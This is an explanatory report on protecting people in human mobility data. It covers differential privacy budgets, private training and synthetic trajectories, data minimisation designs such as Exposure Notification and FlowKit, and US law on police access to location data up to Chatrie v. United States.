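For counts, publishers usually add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is *Δ*/*ε*, where *Δ* is the most that one person can change the count. Suppose 120 people travel from a suburb to Harbour each day, and each can add at most one trip to the day's count. An attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara is one of them.

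| | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 trip | 10 trips |
| Range of the published figure, 95% of the time | 117 to 123 | 90 to 150 |
| Highest the attacker's 50% can rise after one release | 73% | 52.5% |
| Highest it can rise after 30 daily releases | Almost 100% | 95% |

The noise also protects against an attacker who subtracts one overlapping table from another. At *ε* = 0.1, the two Harbour counts might come out as 1,846 and 1,829, and the attacker would learn almost nothing about one phone from the difference of 17.

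The last row of the table is so much worse because privacy losses add up. If Mara makes the trip every day, 30 releases with an *ε* of 0.1 each have a combined *ε* of 3. An attacker can average the 30 figures to cancel out much of the noise. Simple addition somewhat overstates the total. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024), a study of attacks on noisy location counts, includes a more exact theorem that gives 2.0 instead of 3 if the operator accepts a *δ* of about 1 in 55,000.

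To keep the simple total at 1 for the whole month, the operator would have to use an *ε* of 1/30 each day. The average error would be 30 trips, a quarter of the true daily flow. Publishing one monthly total would be much more accurate. Mara could add up to 30 trips to a total of 3,600, so noise averaging 30 trips would protect her whole month at *ε* = 1, with an error under 1%. The health agency would lose the daily changes, which matter for tracking a lockdown, but several of the forecasts described earlier used monthly data.

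### Protecting one trip or one person

The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four units that a publisher might protect: a single location, a run of several locations, a complete trajectory, or everything from one person. Protecting a larger unit takes more noise. Protecting each location separately works only for short trajectories, because an attacker can use the connections between locations in a long one.

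Suppose the operator protects each trip at *ε* = 0.1. On Tuesday, Mara goes from home to work, then to the clinic, then home, so the limit for her whole day is 0.3. If she made three trips every day for 30 days, her limit would be 9, though the operator could still truthfully advertise an *ε* of 0.1. With a limit of 9, some results could be up to about 8,100 times more likely with her data than without it.

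*The impact of inter-city mobility on urban welfare* (2021) used a Google dataset of weekly flows that limits how much one person can affect the count for each route. Google counted distinct people instead of trips, so someone who made ten journeys on one route counted once. It then added Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.66 and removed flows with a noisy count below 100. A flow of 120 people would have an average error of only 1.5 people. But the *ε* of 0.66 applies to each route, so someone who travelled on five routes in a week could have a total *ε* of 3.3, which means weaker privacy protection.

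### Google's Community Mobility Reports

From April 2020, Google published reports for health authorities on how visits to shops, parks, stations and other places had changed during the pandemic. The data came from people who had switched on Google's Location History, which is off by default. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the noise that Google added to each day's figures.

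| Daily figure | Noise scale for a country or state | Noise scale for a county | *ε* for one person's day, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People visiting each kind of public place | 9.09 people | 4.55 people | 1.76 |
| Average time at home | 218 hours on the total and 18.2 people on the count | 109 hours on the total and 9.09 people on the count | 0.44 |
| People at work for over an hour | 9.09 people | 4.55 people | 0.44 |

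Someone who visits many kinds of place in a day could affect many counts. Google therefore kept at most four combinations of place category and area per person at each geographic level, and dropped the rest at random. In American counties, 99% of users had three or fewer on an average day, so the cap reduced accuracy only slightly. A single visit has an *ε* of 0.44 across the three levels, and four visits have 1.76. Adding the home and work figures brings the total for one person's day to 2.64.

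The noise hardly affects large counts. If 5,000 users in a county visited a grocery shop, the average error would be under 0.1%. Time at home needs more noise because one person can change the total by up to 12 hours. That noise would shift the average time at home by about 39 seconds in a county with 10,000 users, but by 33 minutes in a county with 200.

Google compared each figure with the median for the same weekday in the five weeks from 3 January to 6 February 2020, and published only the percentage change. It left out areas smaller than three square kilometres, noisy counts below 100, and any change with at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. It applied the minimum to the noisy counts because a cut-off on the true count would itself leak information. One extra person could raise a true count from 99 to 100 and make a figure appear.

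The formal guarantee covers one person for one day. Adding the daily *ε* values gives a total of 79 for 30 days, which is too high to be a useful limit on privacy loss. The guarantee therefore can't rule out exposure over that period, but this doesn't mean that the reports exposed anyone, because an attacker would still have to detect one person's visits in the figures for a whole county. Google tried to limit the privacy loss over time. When it improved its methods, it estimated one correction for a whole group of old figures instead of recalculating each one, typically using a tenth of the usual *ε*.

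The reports could show whether people in a county were staying at home, but not how many people moved between areas. A health agency would have needed another data source to model an epidemic across several districts.

### Private training

Developers can apply differential privacy while they train a model, usually with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer works out how each trajectory in a small batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change. DP-SGD first limits the size of each trajectory's contribution, *g*, to a maximum, *C*:

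clipped *g* = *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖)

If *C* is 1 and Mara's trajectory would change two parameters by 3 and 4, her contribution has size 5, and clipping reduces the changes to 0.6 and 0.8. The computer then sums the clipped contributions, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the number of trajectories in the batch. A running total of the privacy loss gives the final *ε*. The noise matters less in a large batch, so the method works better with a lot of data.

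Buchholz and colleagues measured how much quality is lost when models that generate trajectories are trained privately. They used 1.56 million taxi trips from Porto and 69,504 trajectories from 182 people in GeoLife, a public GPS dataset. At an *ε* of 10, the loss was too large for most practical uses, particularly with the smaller dataset. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data step by step, performed best without private training, but the best models with it were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce artificial data and another to distinguish it from real data.

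Their guarantee protects one trajectory at a time, but GeoLife has an average of 382 trajectories per person. Adding up an *ε* of 10 for each trajectory gives 3,820 for the average person, which provides no meaningful formal protection. Private training at this level may still make real attacks harder, but the published *ε* is a poor measure of how safe a person in GeoLife would be.

Cai and colleagues found that private training sharply reduced accuracy, but this may be partly because their datasets were small. A phone operator training on data from millions of customers might lose much less accuracy.

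In a test on a general forecasting model, private training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports how many training records an attack could detect while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. With the most noise tested, the attack detected 3.26% of training records, which was less than half as many as without private training but still about 33 times the 0.1% that guessing would detect. The model did not predict people's movements, so a mobility model might leak more or less.

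A claimed privacy guarantee can also be wrong. *SoK* (2024), a review of ways to protect trajectory data, found that several methods relied on flawed proofs of differential privacy and that later work had built on them. A health agency would therefore be safer using a well-tested software library than a new method that only its inventors have checked.

### Federated learning and sharing a model

In federated learning, each organisation or phone keeps its own records and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which averages the changes from all participants and returns the result, and the process repeats many times. The raw records never leave the participants, so neither thieves nor police could get them from the coordinator. But the finished model can still memorise trajectories, and the changes each participant sends may reveal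 something about its records. Federated learning therefore gives no formal privacy guarantee unless the participants also clip their contributions and add noise.

In MoveGCL, a method by Yuan and colleagues, each organisation passes a model to the next, which avoids the repeated exchange that federated methods require. They compared it with LightTR, a federated method, using the same underlying model for both. MoveGCL's top prediction was correct more often in all six American cities, by 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points.

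The benefit over working alone was also modest. In five cities, MoveGCL was 1.0 to 3.5 points more accurate than the best model trained only on that city's data, but in Chicago a DeepMove model trained on local data did slightly better than MoveGCL. An organisation with plenty of its own data would have to weigh this gain against the risk of letting others run a model trained on its customers' movements.

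MoveGCL also passes on a little real data with the model. To generate an artificial trajectory for an earlier city, an organisation picks a starting place from those of the city's real trajectories of the same length. If only one trajectory in Atlanta had 61 steps, the list of starting places for that length would reveal where it began, possibly at someone's home. Requiring a minimum number of trajectories for each length or adding noise would fix the problem, but Yuan and colleagues state that they used no additional privacy mechanism. Their figures for *ε* are estimates based on how closely the model's outputs resembled certain real trajectories. Estimates from one kind of test cannot replace a privacy guarantee, which has to hold for every possible output and every attack.

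### Synthetic trajectories

Synthetic trajectories are artificial movement records generated by a model trained on real ones. A health agency could use them to test software or run an agent-based simulation without giving analysts anyone's actual movements. Whether they protect the people in the training data depends on how the developer built the model.

Some methods carry a formal privacy guarantee. PrivTrace, which Buchholz and colleagues used for comparison, divides a city into squares, builds differentially private Markov models of the moves between them, and generates trajectories by taking random steps through these models. The trajectories keep the guarantee because further processing of a differentially private result does not weaken its privacy protection. PrivTrace's loss of quality was similar to that of privately trained neural networks.

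Most recent neural generators have no such guarantee. In *TrajFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on about three million trajectories that a Japanese company had gathered through more than 140 apps. The user chooses a departure time, a means of transport, and start and end zones, and the model turns random numbers into a GPS path. It can generate trips across all of Japan, a task on which the earlier models they tested did much worse.

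Li and colleagues argue that this protects privacy because the user enters only general information and each path starts from random numbers. But they trained the model on detailed GPS paths. To discourage memorisation, they hid the user's choices at random during training, and they report that the generated paths always differed from those in the training data. This doesn't rule out near-copies, since a training path moved by one metre would also differ from the original.

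Generated paths even score higher on their quality measure when they are closer to real trips. For each generated path, they found the nearest real path, matched the two as closely as possible along their length, and measured the largest remaining gap. For trips across Japan, the median gap was 192 metres, and for a tenth of the paths it was 72 metres or less. Many people use the same railway line or main road, so a small gap does not prove copying. In a rural area, however, a path that ends within 72 metres of a real one could point to a particular house. Much of the risk is removed because TrajFlow generates single trips without user codes, so it would not reproduce Mara's whole week.

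Other generators model each person separately. In *Modeling Human Spatial Mobility Patterns with the Lévy Flight Cluster Model*, Wolff, Dobra and colleagues (2025) used 12 weeks of commercial location data from 293 phones. Their model learns where a person spends time and how likely they are to return to each place, then generates new movements. They present it as a way to anonymise data, but stress that the artificial movements closely resemble the person's own. An artificial version of Mara would probably still spend its nights near her home. The researchers also use the model to estimate how much people's activities overlap, even if their phones recorded locations at different times, which could help investigators as well as epidemiologists.

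Privacy tests of synthetic data are rare and sometimes measure the wrong thing. *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to distinguish real training trajectories from synthetic ones were right only 50% to 60% of the time, and presents this as evidence of strong privacy. But the classifiers would also be right 50% of the time if the generator had copied its training data exactly, because the copies would be identical to the originals. A membership test has to compare real trajectories used in training with real trajectories that were left out.

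Bouras and colleagues ran such a test on four generators, with full access to each model. They measured the results by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Generator | Type | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | GeoLife | 0.70 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | Foursquare check-ins in New York | 0.50 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | Taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.50 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | Taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.49 |

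MoveSim clearly leaked, but the attack used the part of the model that judges whether trajectories are real, which a publisher can keep secret by releasing only the generator or its output. The other scores are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because an average can hide a few people at high risk and a stronger attack might succeed. LSTM-TrajGAN takes a real trajectory as input and, according to earlier work cited by Buchholz and colleagues, can return it almost unchanged if trained too long. A model can therefore pass a membership test on its training data and still expose trajectories that people enter later.

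### Google's protections for PDFM

For privacy, Google's PDFM relies on aggregating data and keeping only common search phrases and place categories, with no published guarantee of differential privacy for the embeddings. The 2024 version required at least 20 searches for each phrase in a postal code. Agarwal and colleagues report that every phrase they kept appeared at least 14,000 times in the dataset, and that they removed the text of the phrases before further analysis. They scaled the counts in each postal code to add up to 100, so the model never received the number of searches. They included only place categories found in at least 5% of postal codes.

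These rules hide rare phrases better than they hide a person who searches for a common one very often. Agarwal and colleagues state the minimum as a number of searches, so one resident who searched for a medicine 20 times in a month might reach that minimum alone. The Community Mobility Reports avoided this problem by counting people.

After the change to broader topics, searches for several tuberculosis drugs might all count towards one topic. This hides the exact words and makes each count larger, so one person's searches stand out less. However, pooling could also make a sensitive subject visible in a small area where each phrase alone would have fallen below the minimum. The effect on privacy depends on how broad the topics are and whether Google applies the minimum before or after grouping the phrases.

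Bell and colleagues describe monthly embeddings covering two years, so an attacker could compare up to 24 embeddings of each area. Without added noise, there is no formal limit on what these comparisons could reveal about one resident.

### Why these methods do not protect groups

All these methods aim to keep results about areas accurate while hiding individuals. In the earlier example, 12% of Northside's residents had no right to remain in the country. If the district has 50,000 residents, that is 6,000 people, and noise that changes the count by ten on average would leave the figure at 12.0%. Differential privacy guarantees that the figure would be almost the same without Mara's data, but immigration officers who use the figure may still stop her because she lives in Northside. Bouras and colleagues also note that differential privacy does not prevent an attacker from inferring general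 properties of a dataset, such as the characteristics of its population.

More noise would not solve this. To hide the difference between Northside's 12% and the city's 3%, the publisher would have to add errors of about 4,500 people. Errors that large would also hide differences that a health agency needs to see, such as an infection rate four times the usual level in one neighbourhood.

Removing a sensitive input may not help much either, because other inputs often contain the same information. Agarwal and colleagues used PDFM to estimate incomes in counties hidden from the model and obtained an R² of 0.68. The search data alone gave 0.66, and the maps and busyness data alone gave 0.64. If Google removed all search data from the model, a police force could therefore still use it to find poor neighbourhoods almost as accurately.

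## Data minimisation: limits on collection, storage, access and purpose

Noise and aggregation protect people in the data an organisation releases, but police can still ask for the original records. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing no more personal data than the stated purpose needs. A health agency can start by requesting less data, then limit how long it keeps them, who may use them and for what purpose.

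### Fitting the data to the health question

Suppose the health agency in Mara's city needs only daily flows between Northside, Centre and Harbour, but receives pseudonymous records of a million phone subscribers. If each subscriber leaves four records a day, as Mara did, the agency has 120 million records after 30 days. The flow tables for the same period contain 180 numbers, six for each day. The phone operator could build those tables itself and send only the tables to the agency.

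| Item in the records | Why the operator needs it to build the table | What the agency receives |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Not needed, because a code is enough | Nothing |
| Code, such as 7F3A | To see that the same phone changed district | Nothing |
| Numbers called | Not needed | Nothing |
| Time of each record | To put a phone's locations in order | The date |
| Cell tower | To find the district | The district |

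If police investigating the fire in Harbour then asked the agency, it could tell them that 12,480 people travelled there from Centre on Tuesday, but not that 7F3A was one of them. The police could still go to the operator for the original records.

Cutting too much detail can make data misleading. *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (Balsari, Buckee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wildfire in California, where aggregated data may show people moving towards the fire. If 900 residents flee on Monday, 200 firefighters arrive on Tuesday and 800 residents return by Friday, the weekly total shows a net movement of 100 people towards the fire, while daily figures show the evacuation. Data for a dense city such as Mumbai also needs to be aggregated over smaller areas than data for the countryside.

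However, Balsari and colleagues report that researchers sought finer data during the Covid-19 pandemic, while public health officials had a greater need for findings they could act on.

### Leaving records with the phone operator

The place where individual records are stored largely determines what police could get from a health agency.

| Design | Who stores individual records | What the health agency has |
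|---|---|---|
| Central database, as in Norway's first Smittestopp app | The health agency | Users' locations and contacts |
| Queries to a phone operator, as in OPAL and FlowKit | The operator | Counts |
| Contacts on the phone until a positive test, as in TraceTogether | The user, then the health agency | Contacts of infected users |
| Contacts always on the phone, as in Exposure Notification | The user | Random keys from infected users |

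FlowKit is free software from Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data for governments and aid agencies. The operator installs it on a server inside its own network and loads pseudonymous call records. An analyst elsewhere sends a query, such as the number of trips between districts on Tuesday, with an access token that lists the types of query and sizes of area the analyst may use. The software calculates and returns a table. Flowminder's standard code for such tables drops any count of 15 or fewer subscribers. The analyst never sees individual call records, and the server logs the queries.

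OPAL, short for Open Algorithms, limits analysts to a set of published algorithms, and a local council advises on which uses are ethical and useful. Its developers piloted it with phone operators in Senegal and Colombia from 2017. These controls make it harder to slip in a query about one person, but an epidemiologist with a new question has to wait for someone to write and approve an algorithm for it.

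Other companies allow more freedom. Cuebiq, an American location-data company, lets approved researchers run their own scripts on records of individual devices. The records stay on Cuebiq's servers, and the researchers take away results at an agreed level of detail. At Telenor, a Norwegian phone group, the research unit aggregates tower-level data before outside academics receive it. Of these designs, Cuebiq's suits complex research best but requires the most trust, because researchers work with individual trajectories.

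None of these systems reduces the data that the operator or broker stores. They also need a rule for trained models, because a mobility prediction model that an analyst trains on the operator's server and takes away may contain memorised trajectories. An operator that checks only tables for small counts would miss them.

### How Exposure Notification kept contacts on phones

In May 2020, Apple and Google released Exposure Notification, a system that health authorities could use to build contact-tracing apps. Suppose Mara sits beside a man in the clinic's waiting room, both use such an app, and she later tests positive.

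1. Each day, Mara's phone generates a random key and keeps it. From the key, it calculates a different code for every ten-minute period, or 144 codes a day. Without the key, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone.
2. Her phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth. The man's phone stores the code with the time and signal strength, and deletes it after 14 days.
3. After her positive test, the health authority gives Mara a one-time password. If she agrees, her phone uploads its own daily keys for up to the past 14 days. It does not upload the codes it received from other people.
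4. The man's phone downloads the keys of everyone who has reported a positive test. It recalculates the 144 codes for each key and searches for them in its own log.
5. If the matching codes show that the two phones were close enough for long enough, his phone warns him. The health authority sets the thresholds but does not learn that he received a warning.

Police who obtained the server's data would get random keys and no list of meetings. The phones do not record locations for the system, and Apple and Google barred apps that used it from requesting location access.

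Anyone who had placed Bluetooth receivers around the city could still use Mara's published keys to link her codes and follow her for a day at a time. In 2021 the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android phones also wrote the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google issued a fix.

Health agencies lost a lot of information. Contact tracers could not phone the man to check whether he had isolated or discover that several infected people had visited the same restaurant. They could not easily spot false alarms either, such as a match through the wall between two flats.

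A contact-tracing app can report anonymous totals, so researchers can measure its overall effect without a central list of contacts. The app for England and Wales sent the health service daily summaries that included the user's postal district. Using district-level data, an Oxford-led team of epidemiologists estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases between October and December 2020 by one method and 594,000 by another. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that contact tracing can help without such a list.

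The British government first tried a central design, but abandoned that app in June 2020 after tests in which it detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, largely because Apple limits how apps use Bluetooth in the background. In April 2021, the health service wanted infected users of its new app to upload a list of the venues they had visited. Apple and Google blocked the update under their rules, and the health service released a version without the upload. This preserved the limit on data collection, but it also meant that two American companies had overruled an elected government on a question of public health. Critics of the central design welcomed the result, though the companies could use the same power to block a change that most people wanted.

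### Google's move of Location History to phones

Google made a similar change to a much larger dataset. Location History, the service behind the Community Mobility Reports, logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. More than 500 million people had turned it on, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Google stored all their records in one central database, which made it the main target of geofence requests in the United States. Google received its first request in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple reported 36 in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

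In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History records to users' phones and encrypt any backups so that it could not read them (quoted in emptywheel, *Google Kills the Geofence Capability*). By July 2025 it had deleted or moved all the records on its servers. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that it can therefore no longer answer geofence requests based on Location History.

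Google also cut the default time before automatic deletion from 18 months to three months. In the case before the court, police applied for a warrant 25 days after a bank robbery, so the shorter limit alone would not have stopped them from getting the data. Storing the data on users' devices would have stopped them, because they would have needed to know whose phone to search.

That protection can also make suspects harder to identify. The data led police to Okello Chatrie, whom they had not identified from witnesses or security footage. Investigators can still look for other sources, such as a phone operator's list of every phone that used a certain tower. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* argues that searches of this kind have moved to such sources. EPIC's *US Supreme Court Hears Whether Smartphone Location Data Warrants Infringe Users’ Privacy* (2026) reports that Matthew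 Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also said the government increasingly seeks the data from phone operators and other companies. Neither publication gives figures, so it is unclear how much of Google's share of these searches has moved elsewhere.

The change would make it harder for Google to repeat its Community Mobility Reports, which compared new records with stored ones from before the pandemic. In a future pandemic, phones would have to calculate the counts themselves and send only totals or noisy values. Google still produces monthly data on how busy places are for its PDFM embeddings, so it has evidently kept some way of counting visits, but the PDFM documentation does not describe the method.

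### Retention limits and early deletion

A retention limit restricts how far back anyone can look. A sunset clause ends a programme on a set date unless the government renews it. Both protect people even if a later government wants to use the data differently, provided officials delete the data.

Norway's first Smittestopp app, released in April 2020, uploaded GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts to a central database, which deleted them after 30 days. The regulation governing the app was due to expire that December. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health wanted the data both to warn infected people's contacts and to study how restrictions affected movement, but users could not agree to one purpose without the other.

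In June 2020 Norway's data protection authority gave notice that it intended to ban the app from processing personal data. It considered the intrusion disproportionate because few people were infected at the time and too few used the app for it to work well. It also thought the institute had not shown why contact tracing required GPS. The institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. In December it released a new app based on Exposure Notification.

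The regulator objected to what the app collected, which the time limits did not change. During any 30-day period, the database still contained a detailed record of each user's movements. The early deletion also depended on an independent authority willing to confront the health institute during a pandemic.

Short retention can make research harder. Balsari and colleagues note that phone operators typically cannot keep call records indefinitely, partly because of conditions in their radio licences, so studies have been limited to particular periods. An operator could preserve much of the data's research value by calculating daily flow tables before it deletes the records. Epidemiologists would then have a baseline from before an outbreak, although they could not later study questions that need individual trajectories.

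### Why deleting data does not delete a model

Deleting training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. If the agency had trained the two-place Markov chain described earlier, the model would still contain the count of Mara's trip from N4 to C2 and then H1 after the agency deleted its call records.

The agency could remove Mara's data from a simple chain by subtracting her trips from the counts. In a neural network, her records have influenced parameters that also store patterns from everyone else, so there is no separate entry to remove. The surest remedy is to retrain the network without her data, which is impossible if the agency has already deleted everyone else's. Researchers are developing methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these methods have removed all of one person's influence.

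A retention policy therefore needs to cover models as well as records. The agency could set an expiry date for each model and record the datasets used to train it. It should also test each model for memorisation before deleting the records, since audits like the one by Kouam and colleagues need the training trajectories. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models, but an agency can plan for deletion from the start instead of waiting for an order.

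### Licences, review boards and query logs

Once data or a model leaves its owner's servers, the owner must rely mainly on contracts to control how it is used. Meta, for example, shares its more detailed movement data with approved universities, charities and UN agencies. In 2022 these included 550 organisations and research groups across 70 countries. They may download the files but may not pass them to anyone else, according to Balsari and colleagues. But they may share maps and other analysis made from the data, so a police force could receive a map of crowded neighbourhoods without anyone breaking the rule.

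A licence could close this gap by banning specific uses, such as re-identification and law enforcement, and extending the ban to maps, embeddings and models made from the data. Someone would still have to detect violations, and a private contract cannot by itself override a valid court order.

Review boards can reject a proposed use before it begins. Universities usually require researchers to submit movement studies to an ethics board and state their purpose. These boards grew out of medical research on identifiable patients, so they may exempt aggregated data or overlook harm to a neighbourhood as a whole. The Governance Lab at New York University has proposed data assemblies, in which residents, civil-rights groups, officials and data holders discuss which uses are acceptable. It held the first in New York. An assembly can raise risks that a board of academics might miss, but it cannot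 force a company to share or withhold data.

Query logs are useful only if someone outside the team reads them. A log might show that an analyst who normally requests district tables began to ask about one tower every Tuesday evening. But if only the analyst's manager can see the log, it offers little protection against a use the manager has approved. Publishing the agreement would also help, because outsiders could compare the promised uses with later projects.

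### Access to PDFM embeddings

Google's terms for PDFM embeddings matter because a buyer could use the embeddings to direct patrols as easily as to direct vaccines. When *Insights into population dynamics* (Schottlander and Prasad, 2024) announced the first embeddings, researchers had to request them through a form. The mapping company CARTO now offers a tool that loads embeddings for American counties and ZIP-code areas, and CARTO's *Geospatial Foundation Models* mentions no restrictions on their use.

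Google also sells the embeddings as a product called Population Dynamics Insights. It provides them for cells of roughly three to six square kilometres, according to Google Maps Platform's *From Static Maps to Geospatial AI*, which advertises the product to retailers, financial firms, health organisations and the public sector. Data for a full country requires a paid licence and is monthly from October 2023 onward, while free samples cover a single month (Google's *Understand the data*).

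The product applies minimisation to its inputs. Customers cannot get search histories, individual traces or raw movement patterns, according to Google's *About Population Dynamics Insights data*. The newest version also separates the busyness data (66 of the 330 numbers) from the data on shops and other places. A health agency could therefore test whether its model needs the busyness numbers and leave them out if not.

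Limits on purpose are much harder to find. The product's documentation and announcement do not mention a ban on police or immigration use. Google's *Population dynamics reference* describes it as a preview product under the general terms for Google's mapping services. Those terms' rules for preview products cover matters such as support, changes and liability. They also let Google add written conditions for particular products, so some customers may face restrictions that the public cannot see.

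Google has set clearer limits for some related products. Its terms for Places Insights, which provides data about businesses and other places, forbid customers to de-anonymise the content or use the service for decisions that affect an individual's rights (Google, 2025). The terms do not mention law enforcement. A police force could argue that choosing which district to patrol is not a decision about any individual, although residents of that district would be stopped more often.

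Google could easily write a ban on using the embeddings to target policing or immigration enforcement, but enforcing it would be harder because a customer can download the embeddings and train a model on its own computers. Google could at least ask public-sector customers to declare their purpose, and publish a list of those customers.

### Whether such limits hold under pressure

Technical limits have a better record than legal ones. Apple and Google kept to their rule on location data when the British health service asked for more, and Google no longer keeps a central copy of Location History that police could obtain. A legal ban did not stop the Mainz health office from helping police in the Luca case.

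Organisational limits can work as long as a company is willing to defend them. Google says it has objected to more than 3,000 geofence requests since 2022, and that police never replied to over 2,500 of its objections. A court rejected one request that covered more than a thousand people at funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. These figures come from Google, which had an interest in presenting itself as a defender of privacy, but they suggest that police often gave up when a company resisted. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology?* reports that Lyft, Uber and Apple have also dismissed such demands.

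There is little evidence on whether contracts with health researchers keep movement data from police. Balsari and colleagues report that health agencies in a large city on the American East Coast asked researchers not to share movement data with police, but do not say whether police ever requested the data. There seems to be no public case of a court testing a licence that banned police use.

### The objection that strict limits leave agencies unprepared

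Many epidemiologists fear that limits on data will delay the response when an outbreak begins. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many scientists and officials in most countries could not get call records, according to Balsari and colleagues. Most of those who did already had relationships with operators. Contracts took so long to negotiate that new partnerships were rarely possible during an emergency.

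For *Nontraditional Data in Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, Mazzoli, Varela-Lasheras and colleagues surveyed 29 European disease modellers about their work during the pandemic. About 66% of the datasets the modellers had wanted to use had at least one access problem. Owners were reluctant to share 30% of non-traditional datasets, such as phone data, compared with 15% of traditional health datasets. Only 10% of the modellers, or about three people, said they could use all the data they needed.

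The survey was small, and its respondents naturally wanted more data. They also had problems with late delivery, poor comparability and bias, which looser privacy rules would not fix. The survey is therefore better evidence of poor preparation than of excessive privacy protection.

The objection is stronger for a new disease, because nobody can know in advance which details will matter. If an infection turned out to spread mainly in markets, an agency that had ruled out anything more detailed than district-level flows would have to start negotiating for finer data while cases were rising.

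Much of this conflict disappears if agencies and operators agree on terms before an emergency. Spain's transport ministry has published tables of movement between areas since early 2020, in partnership with the phone operator Orange and an analytics company, so modellers do not have to negotiate for them. In the Netherlands, a group led by Erasmus Medical Center is preparing a similar supply of movement data for respiratory epidemics. Mazzoli and colleagues also recommend inventories of available data, common standards and exercises in which agencies practise using the data.

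Balsari and colleagues call for standard contract language in agreements that cover finer data, and point to a project that collects existing agreements so that others can reuse their clauses. They also cite the International Charter for Space and Major Disasters, under which satellite companies release images at a pre-agreed level of detail once certain conditions are met.

The operator in Mara's city could adopt the same approach. It would always supply district flows, but would supply counts of visits to individual markets only after the health agency declared an outbreak. Access to the market counts would end after 60 days unless an independent board renewed it. The agreement would name the permitted users, ban transfers to police and set a deletion date for any models.

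Such an arrangement also creates a permanent capability, so it matters who can declare the emergency. Balsari and colleagues note that several governments used pandemic powers over phone records to track individuals as well as populations. If the same ministry controlled the health agency and the police, it could activate the agreement for a protest as well as an outbreak. Limiting the operator's software to producing counts would reduce the damage, because even a false declaration would not give the ministry anyone's trajectory.

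## United States law on government access and commercial sale

A contract that bars police from using a health agency's data cannot override a valid court order, so the data's protection depends largely on when police need one. The main rule is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge. The amendment does not restrict companies that collect and sell location data. Several narrower laws do, but they may give little protection to a data broker's record of a clinic visit, even when the law protects the clinic's own record of it.

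### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

In the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court ruled that people who give information to a business accept the risk that the business will pass it to police. Under this third-party doctrine, police could get most company records without a warrant.

The Court made an exception for phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's cell-tower records from phone operators. Resch explains in *Surveillance for Sale* that they used a court order that required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. A warrant requires probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Court held that obtaining seven days of tower records was a search and generally required a warrant.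 It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period also required one.

It answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and police got a warrant for Google's Location History data. Google supplied the data in three steps.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 |
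| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right afterwards. Lopez (2026) writes in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that the other two people apparently had nothing to do with the crime.

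The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found Google's records even more revealing than the tower records in *Carpenter*. Location History typically logged a phone's location 720 times a day, compared with 101 times for Carpenter's tower records, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on. Police could also choose any place and look back in time, which they could never have done by following people in person.

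The government argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted police surveillance for being brief. In the 1967 wiretap case that produced the modern privacy test, police had recorded only 18 minutes of calls.

The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan noted that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. More broadly, she wrote that people who use ordinary phone services are not sharing their data in the usual sense of wanting a company to see it.

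Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but rejected the test of whether someone reasonably expects privacy. He reasoned that Chatrie could view, edit and delete the records, so they were his property, like a diary he had left with someone else.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He thought two hours of someone's movements around a credit union revealed far less than a week of movements, and that most Google users managed well without Location History. He also objected that the ruling would not help Chatrie and that it concerned a method that no longer works, since Google now keeps these records on users' phones.

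Alito's best objection is that bank and card records can also reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, yet the Constitution still does not require a warrant for them. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find a two-part test in Kagan's opinion: whether the data is highly sensitive, and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to use it. Even with that test, courts will have to decide case by case how sensitive each kind of record is.

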